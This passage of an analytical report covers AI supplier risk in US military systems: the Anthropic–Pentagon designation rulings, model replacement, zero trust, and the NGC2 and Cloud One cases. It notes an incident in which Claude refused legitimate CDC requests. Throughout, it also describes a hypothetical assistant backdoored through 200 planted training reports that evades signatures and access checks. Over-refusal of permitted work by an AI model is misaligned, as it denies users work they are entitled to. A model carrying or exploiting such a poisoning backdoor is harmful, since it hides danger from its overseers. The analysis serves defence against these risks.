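| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk |
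| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| 5 or 6 March (accounts differ) | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends one designation and Trump's order |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
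| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

As MeriTalk explained in April, the split meant that Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could still work for other government agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it.

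### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's technical case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

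According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, two Anthropic executives answered with a detailed description of how the Pentagon receives and runs the model:

- Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and after that it cannot reach, alter or shut down the deployed copy.
- The deployed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see what users ask it.
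- Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which replaces the old one completely.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.

The government produced no evidence against any of this, and in the California case it stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. On these facts, nobody could replace the model without the Pentagon's knowledge, although this can happen to customers who rent one.

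The government's lawyers then turned to future versions, arguing that Anthropic could secretly train its own policy views into a new model before delivering it, which is a model-level risk. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks planned for it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

Her answer was fair on the record in front of her, but it would not reassure a security engineer much, because the assistant with the bridge backdoor also passed its acceptance test. Michael's worry about hidden behaviour was therefore reasonable in general, but it applied equally to every other supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May,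 Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box. Replacing Claude with another company's language model would not remove either concern.

The government said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Michael cited the company's public criticism and one of its executives questioning a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. He did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

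### Two laws and two answers

The courts reached different results partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law in Judge Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She concluded that Congress meant covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur.

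Judge Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had failed to give it a hearing first. She pointed out that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

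The D.C. Circuit applied a broader 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

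There seems to be less evidence of such refusals in military use than that sentence suggests. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Still, the incident shows that refusals trained into a model for good reasons can interfere with legitimate government work.

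Katsas also answered Anthropic's point that it has no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will eventually need a newer version, and Anthropic decides how to train it. This is the majority's best technical argument. Holding a copy of the weights doesn't remove that dependence, and at the current pace of AI development an old model loses much of its value within a year.

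Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress was concerned with deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice. She also warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

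The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it was retaliating against public criticism, while the majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the majority's reading gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

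### An open limit and a hidden one

Whatever the laws mean, a buyer planning for supplier-level risk needs to keep several possibilities apart.

| What a supplier might do | Evidence in Anthropic's case | Does a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off or alter a model already in use | Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access, and the government did not rebut it | Yes, if the replacement is ready |
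| Prohibit some uses in the contract | Anthropic did this openly | Yes, if the other supplier accepts the buyer's terms |
| Train the next version to refuse some tasks | Anthropic openly trains restrictions into its models | Partly, because other suppliers' models also refuse some tasks |
| Hide harmful behaviour in the next version | The government reported no evidence of it | Only if somebody compares the models' answers |

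The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the Pentagon's case well. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This seems right, because a duty officer who loses the report-flagging assistant during a crisis is no better off if the supplier had honourable reasons.

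Motive and openness do affect what the buyer can do about the risk. A buyer can't negotiate over a backdoor it doesn't know about, but the Pentagon could read Anthropic's two prohibitions before signing anything, and had worked under them for two years while giving the company high-level security clearances. It could have asked for different terms or bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

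Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. The dispute was over a label that also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government argued that it could not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor through its ordinary purchasing powers. Judge Lin thought the existing rules on subcontractors were probably enough, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that excluding Claude entirely was quicker than examining every contractor's use of it.

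Some suppliers may also choose not to state their limits if doing so openly can bring them the same label as sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of growing uncertainty for companies that sell to the military. The Pentagon would find it harder to plan around a supplier that kept quiet about its objections and trained its model to refuse certain tasks than around one that put its objections in the contract.

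### Replacing Claude

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. But on 10 September, Michael told journalists that it had been a mistake to rely solely on one model, whether or not there was a dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Both statements can be true, because a model on the market may not yet be approved and running on a classified network.

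The Pentagon's orders show that it was far from having a replacement in place. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a risk to national security and said in the same post that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period.

By 10 September, about six and a half months after the announcement, Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders use intelligence, had moved months earlier. The original 180-day deadline would have fallen in early September, so the move was slightly late, though the conflicting court orders may have complicated it.

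The 90% figure is a spoken estimate from Michael, the official whose memo justified the removal, and it could refer to systems, users or the amount of work. He also said that the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than either. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the new models were being compared with a Claude that the Pentagon was removing and presumably no longer updating.

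Other accounts suggest that the difficulty of dropping Claude depended on how deeply an organisation had built it into its work. Several civilian agencies cut off access within days of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But a chat assistant is easy to switch off, and doing so quickly does not show how well staff managed without it. One of Anthropic's partners changed to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members faced disrupted workflows, cancelled contracts and the need to re-engineer products that included Claude. The associations were arguing against the government, but products built around one model would plausibly need re-engineering.

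The Pentagon avoided the worst version of this risk, a sudden loss of service, because Anthropic couldn't switch off the deployed copies and was offering to help with the transition. A buyer renting a model on the supplier's servers could have gone months without one if the supplier had wanted to leave immediately.

### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon was also adding suppliers to GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. It announced the site in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute ended the plan to add Claude, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026.

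Adding a second and third supplier to the site took almost nine months from the first announcement, even though the companies were willing and the Pentagon wanted them. Security approval presumably took some of that time, since both models had to qualify for use with sensitive unclassified data. A buyer who starts looking for an alternative only when a supplier refuses new terms should expect a similar wait.

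Claude was never on GenAI.mil, so the Pentagon did not have to replace it there. The site's use of three suppliers is therefore weak evidence of how well the classified systems could cope if another supplier left. Michael's remarks about Maven are more relevant, because they show that its users had tried models from at least two other companies. Palantir still supplies Maven, so its users depend on that company whichever model they choose.

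A wider choice of models also left some problems unsolved on the unclassified side. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil rather than the government's models. GenAI.mil had no API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to a model), could not read the official's email, and did not let the official build agents.

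### Choosing a model and checking one

The Pentagon reduced its supplier-level risk. If OpenAI objected to a military use next year, Maven's users could switch to Grok much faster than they switched away from Claude, provided that the Pentagon keeps both models approved and up to date. This protection works only while suppliers differ in the terms they accept. If every leading developer insisted on the same two prohibitions as Anthropic, four contracts would protect the Pentagon no better than one.

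None of this makes a hidden behaviour easier to find. Michael wanted several models because the leading company may change from month to month and because each model has different strengths for different missions. An unnamed official told Vincent that another reason was to avoid being locked in to one vendor. These are all reasons for choosing between models, and none of the officials described using one model to check another.

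Staff can already put the same question to both ChatGPT and Gemini on GenAI.mil, but without an API they could not easily use the site to compare the two models' answers on thousands of reports. Even an automated comparison would miss some errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The report-flagging assistant shows why switching suppliers alone may not be enough. Suppose the military network had built it on Claude and then had to move to another developer's model. The contractor would fine-tune the new model on the same archive, which still contains the planted reports about bridges. The new assistant would probably learn the same backdoor and still label the collapsed bridge "routine".

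A migration makes it unusually easy to look for such problems, because for a few weeks the buyer has both the old and the new model and can run them side by side on live reports. To have a good chance of exposing the bridge backdoor, the contractor would also need a version of the new model that had never learned from the archive. That version would be worse at routine cases, so the duty officer would have to read many harmless disagreements, but the disagreements should also include any report of a collapsed bridge.

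## How military systems combine the three designs

The companies that replaced Anthropic supply models to military networks that are still changing. The Pentagon is due to finish the first stage of its zero-trust programme in 2027, and the Army has tried to build an assured pipeline for machine-learning models. Different offices started these projects at different times, and the clearest published test results are for the networks rather than the models.

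### Zero trust by September 2027

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 required the Pentagon to write a zero-trust strategy. The Pentagon adopted one in October 2022 and gave its components (the military services and defence agencies) until 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to reach what it calls target level. The programme has 152 activities, such as making an inventory of users, and target level requires 91 of them. DefenseScoop's *DOD aiming to accelerate zero trust adoption schedule* (2024) reported that officials had instructions to move significantly faster, but the 2027 deadline still stood in November 2026.

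The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) assessed the plans of 11 of the 45 components and found seven complete. One reason officials gave for the gaps was that they first had to find out what computers and software they owned. They need this inventory because an access rule can't protect a server that nobody has listed.

The auditors also found that the Pentagon had not finished the legally required policies for weapon systems and for operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Randy Resnick, who led the programme, said in September 2025 that a new strategy would appear by January, according to Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025). DefenseScoop reported that the strategy would extend zero trust to weapon systems. The Pentagon then issued separate guidance on operational technology, but Perez reported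 in MeriTalk that it set no deadline and that guidance for weapon systems was still to come. A model that runs on a vehicle or a weapon may therefore have no deadline for zero-trust protection.

Thunderdome, a zero-trust design from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, has the best test result so far. AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward* reports that Thunderdome met all 152 zero-trust activities in 2025, two years early. The testers included red teams, specialists who attack a system as an enemy would. However, DISA's own deputy director announced the result, and it doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to get in. The activities cover users, devices, applications, data, networks, automation and monitoring. A network could complete them all and still run a faulty AI model, such as an assistant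 that ignores collapsed bridges.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that red teams attacking working commands have difficulty disrupting critical missions where well-trained people defend networks that use zero-trust ideas. In its fiscal 2022 assessments, it concluded that even partial zero trust could help if experienced defenders supported it. These findings are encouraging, but they don't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the people, and a command that trains its defenders well is probably better run in other ways too.

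Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, likewise calls it "a dream" to expect a military command to run a complex zero-trust environment without training (quoted in Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*).

With less than ten months to go, the Pentagon still lacks an identity service that covers the whole department. In November 2026 DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype of one, which it describes as "the critical first layer" of the zero-trust architecture (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA's existing identity services cover only some applications, and the policy engine can't decide what an officer or an AI agent may do without first identifying them. Congress had ordered a formal purchasing programme for the department-wide service in the fiscal 2024 act, but DOT&E noted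 that DISA and the Pentagon's chief information officer were seeking a waiver.

### The breach of Cloud One

A breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, shows the risk of putting many separate systems under one set of controls. The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that staff discovered the intrusion during an upgrade in autumn 2026. One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software that manages everything else on the platform, and compared the control plane to a universal remote.

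Buying from four cloud companies does not protect against a flaw in the layer that manages all four. Buyers who sent requests to several AI suppliers through a single library, LiteLLM, had a similar weakness.

Nobody has publicly established who the hackers were or whether they stole anything. It is also unclear from the Reuters account how much of the zero-trust programme Cloud One had adopted, so the breach is a poor test of zero trust as a whole. Experts in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) conclude that zero trust requires continual change and is never complete. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against attacks, but that figure could be accurate only for the attacks they had noticed.

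### An Army system rated "very high risk"

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army system that puts maps, radio, drone control and planning on one display. Anduril, a weapons and software company, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo telling the Army to treat it as "very high risk".

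BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo's central complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. The specific problems were basic ones:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job.
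- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

The first problem is a failure of least privilege, and the second would leave investigators with no record of what an intruder had done. The counts in the third need some care, because automated scanners often flag harmless code. But Chiulli also based his rating on his view that an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, by Pomerleau, quotes another passage in which Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

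Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the company's platform, which doesn't answer the complaints about access or other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing such problems, and Collins (2025) reports that the Army considered them resolved. A prototype could plausibly have had serious gaps that its builders closed within weeks, but the people who said the problems had been fixed were responsible for the system or were selling it.

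By August 2026 the Army could give a better account of security in NGC2, which then had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review, and that the Army had excluded vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In one test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised.

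These controls suit ordinary software well, but neither the code scans nor the monitoring would be likely to reveal the bridge backdoor.

The Army also reduced its choice of suppliers for the common data layer, on which the applications depend. Anduril and Lockheed Martin had tested rival versions of NGC2 with two divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Lockheed is now helping to implement Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, supply other parts of the layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The Army can replace one of the 40 applications fairly easily, but replacing the data layer would be harder, more like the Pentagon's move away from Claude.

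### Project Linchpin and the law on buying AI

Project Linchpin is the Army's attempt at an assured pipeline for models. It is meant to give Army programmes a shared way to prepare data, train or buy models, test them, deliver them to units and retrain them, beginning with models that interpret sensor data. Sharing a pipeline would save each programme from having to build its own checks.

The Army considered asking vendors for full AIBOMs, but in 2024 it moved towards a less detailed summary of each model. Companies had worried about exposing their intellectual property, which was a fair concern, since a complete list of datasets and training methods would help a competitor. But if a summary leaves out a dataset, the Army can't use it to trace the models trained on that dataset.

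Congress has since tried to set minimum standards through procurement law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, contains two main provisions on AI security. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy covering threats such as model tampering, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection. Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that supply AI, including protection against data poisoning, and the Pentagon must write that framework into its purchasing rules.

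The 180 days ended in mid-June 2026. Nearly four months later, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the Pentagon was still moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her statement was an argument for new legislation, not an audit finding.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill that Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed in October. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, and would give the Pentagon 180 days to write the rules. Its main duties are these:

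| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report national-security incidents, such as the theft of model weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model | 7 days after finding that it is material |
| Certify that earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to disclose who can access their models' weights and training, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. This requirement goes further than most of the controls above because it covers a model's behaviour as well as its files. It could help buyers, who otherwise depend on the developer's goodwill to learn what happened in its internal tests.

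However, the bill would do little about the report-flagging assistant. The contractor that fine-tuned it may hold a contract worth far less than $100 million. Even if the bill covered the contractor, the contractor has noticed nothing odd and so has nothing to report. A company that did notice something would have some control over when the seven-day period starts, because it starts only when the company discovers that the problem is material.

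### The assistant in a combined system

Even if the military network adopts all three designs for its assistant, three things could still go wrong. An attacker might swap the weights for those of a model that flags nothing from one unit, the archive might contain the planted bridge reports, or the developer of the underlying model might end the licence.

The contractor first quarantines the archive of 50,000 reports, 200 of which the attacker planted. Officers read a random 500 and check the labels. They have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one planted report, since $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$, and on average they see two. At two minutes a report, the check takes about 17 hours, which is less effort than most of the defences described so far require.

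The officers could see a planted report without discovering the attack. If honest staff mislabel 1% of reports, the officers find about seven wrong labels, five of them innocent mistakes. They will probably correct all seven without investigating further, which leaves 198 planted reports in the archive. To expose the backdoor, somebody has to notice that two of the seven mention a "seasonal bridge inspection" and search the rest of the archive for the phrase.

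The contractor then fine-tunes the model and signs the weights. When the file reaches the secure network, staff verify the signature before they load it. This stops the swap, unless the attacker also has the signing key. The backdoored weights still pass verification because the backdoor was already there when the contractor signed them.

The assistant runs on an isolated network with no connection to the developer. If the developer leaves, the network's copy will keep working, provided the licence allows it, but there will be no improved versions. Isolation does not protect against the backdoor, because the trigger arrives inside an ordinary report and the network has to accept reports.

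Access checks then control who may replace the weights and what the assistant may do. An intruder with a clerk's account can't install another model, but the assistant can still label the collapsed bridge "routine" and leave out the report, which its permissions allow.

Finally, a model from a second supplier classifies every report, and the duty officer sees any report that either model marks as urgent. The second model relies only on written instructions about what counts as urgent, because fine-tuning it on the same archive could give it the same backdoor.

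| Step | Swapped weights | Bridge backdoor | Departing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Missed, because the swap happens later | Exposed if reviewers spot the repeated phrase, otherwise missed | Missed |
| Signed weights | Stopped, unless the attacker has the key | Missed | Missed |
| Isolated network | Stopped if the attacker is outside, missed if the file arrives in an approved transfer | Missed | Partly stopped, because the existing copy keeps running |
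| Access checks | Stopped if the attacker lacks permission to change models | Missed | Missed |
| Second model | Exposed when the two models disagree | Exposed if the second model did not learn it too | Stopped, if the model is approved and ready |

The system can stop the swap at several points but can catch the backdoor at only two, both of which involve examining the content of reports and how a model labels them.

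### Why the layers do not simply multiply

Security plans often multiply the strengths of their layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. If three independent checks each catch 90% of attempts to tamper with a file, an attempt gets past all three only $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ of the time, or 0.1%.

As with Eckhardt and Lee's voting programs, multiplying the checks' miss rates gives too low a figure when some attacks are hard for every check to catch. In the extreme case, all three checks catch the same easy 90% of attacks and miss the same hard 10%, so using all three is no better than using one.

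Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, often because their checks share a dependency. Suppose the contractor, the network's border and the model registry all verify the same signature, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker has stolen the key. An attacker with the key passes every check; otherwise, the checks work independently as before. The overall miss rate is therefore $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001$, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the figure in the security plan. A department-wide identity service or a control plane like Cloud One's could become the same kind of shared dependency.

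None of these three checks examines the model's behaviour, so they all miss a backdoor that the model learned before anyone signed the file, and a fourth check of the same type would not catch it either.

This affects where a buyer should spend the next pound or dollar. Imagine that 95% of attacks tamper with files and 5% put backdoors in training data. (These shares are invented, since nobody knows the true ones.)

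| Defences | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent file checks, each catching 90% of tampering | 5.1% |
| Four such checks | 5.0% |
| Three such checks, plus a behavioural test that catches half of all backdoors | 2.6% |

Once the file checks are good, adding a mediocre behavioural test reduces missed attacks far more than adding another excellent file check. This holds even under quite large changes to the invented shares of attack types. If only one attack in 100 were a backdoor, the behavioural test would cut the miss rate from about 1.1% to 0.6%, while the fourth file check would cut it only to 1.0%.

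When Harper asked Stanton about the break-in at Hugging Face, he said it didn't matter whether the AI agents had meant harm, because the defences against an AI system trying to get into a network are the same either way. This is true of a system attacking from outside, but a backdoored assistant is already inside the network, with a valid signature and the permissions its job requires, so those defences have little to detect or block.

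### How the designs get in each other's way

Adding suppliers protects against the loss of one, but each supplier brings another pipeline to check. When vendors are added faster than their software is checked, a system can end up with applications like those in the NGC2 prototype that the Army hadn't assessed. Models also take time to check. OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

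If three suppliers each release a new model every two months and approval takes three months, the testers receive 18 models a year and have four or five under review at any time. Each supplier also releases its next model before the testers have approved the previous one. The buyer can either skip some versions and run older models, or test each version less thoroughly.

Standardisation would make the testing easier because engineers would have fewer components to check, and Stanton argues that the Pentagon can't safely automate changes to its networks without a standard architecture. But it would also reduce diversity, and attackers would have fewer components to study if every application used the same data layer and identity service.

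Isolation causes delays of its own. Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, describes a "parity gap" in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*. Commercial clouds get new AI services, and security improvements to them, well before air-gapped clouds, which have no connection to outside networks. An agency that isolates its models may therefore be running older, less secure versions.

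NATO faces this trade-off as well. In November 2025 its communications agency ordered an air-gapped version of Google's cloud, with AI tools, for the alliance's joint analysis and training centre in Poland. The arrangement keeps NATO's data under its own control, but NATO still depends on Google for updates and has to bring them across the air gap.

The delay can be dangerous during an emergency. The Straits Times reports that the response to the Cloud One breach blocked updates to applications on the platform just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Air Force staff knew about the flaws but couldn't install the fixes. Blocking changes is a sensible way to stop an intruder from spreading malicious code, but it also prevents staff from fixing flaws the intruder might attack next.

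Some officials say that zero trust instead speeds up software approval. *War Department Advances Zero Trust to Meet 2027 Deadline* (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026) reports conference remarks by Dave Raley of Marine Corps Community Services, which runs shops and family services. He said engineers used to wait 12 to 18 months for a security decision but now get continuous authorisation for a container, a packaged program, in 15 minutes. An improvement that large is believable where a machine can run the same tests on every package. It probably wouldn't carry over to the assistant, because a person would have to choose the tests for a new model and review its mistakes.

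Cross-checking also conflicts with least privilege. The second assistant can't catch the first one's errors unless it reads the same secret reports, so another company's model gets access to them. This risk seems worth taking on an isolated network, provided that neither model can send anything out. But if the second model runs on its supplier's servers, the military has to send every report to that outside company.

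The hardest conflict is over data that has to stay where it is. Stanton wants to let an army corps commander accept the risk of "dirty data" within the corps, as long as a security appliance checks whatever passes into SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. This works well for ordinary data because the appliance can examine the files that cross.

If three bases train a shared assistant by federated learning, only weight updates cross the boundary. An appliance at the boundary could check an update's signature and reject an extreme outlier, but each base would need staff who know what to look for to review its own reports.

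Splitting the archive also makes patterns harder to see. If the attacker had spread the 200 planted reports evenly across the three bases, and each base reviewed 1% of its own archive, each team would typically find one planted report or none. A single mislabelled report about a bridge looks like a clerical error. Only someone who could compare the three bases' corrections would notice the repeated phrase, and privacy rules might also forbid that comparison.
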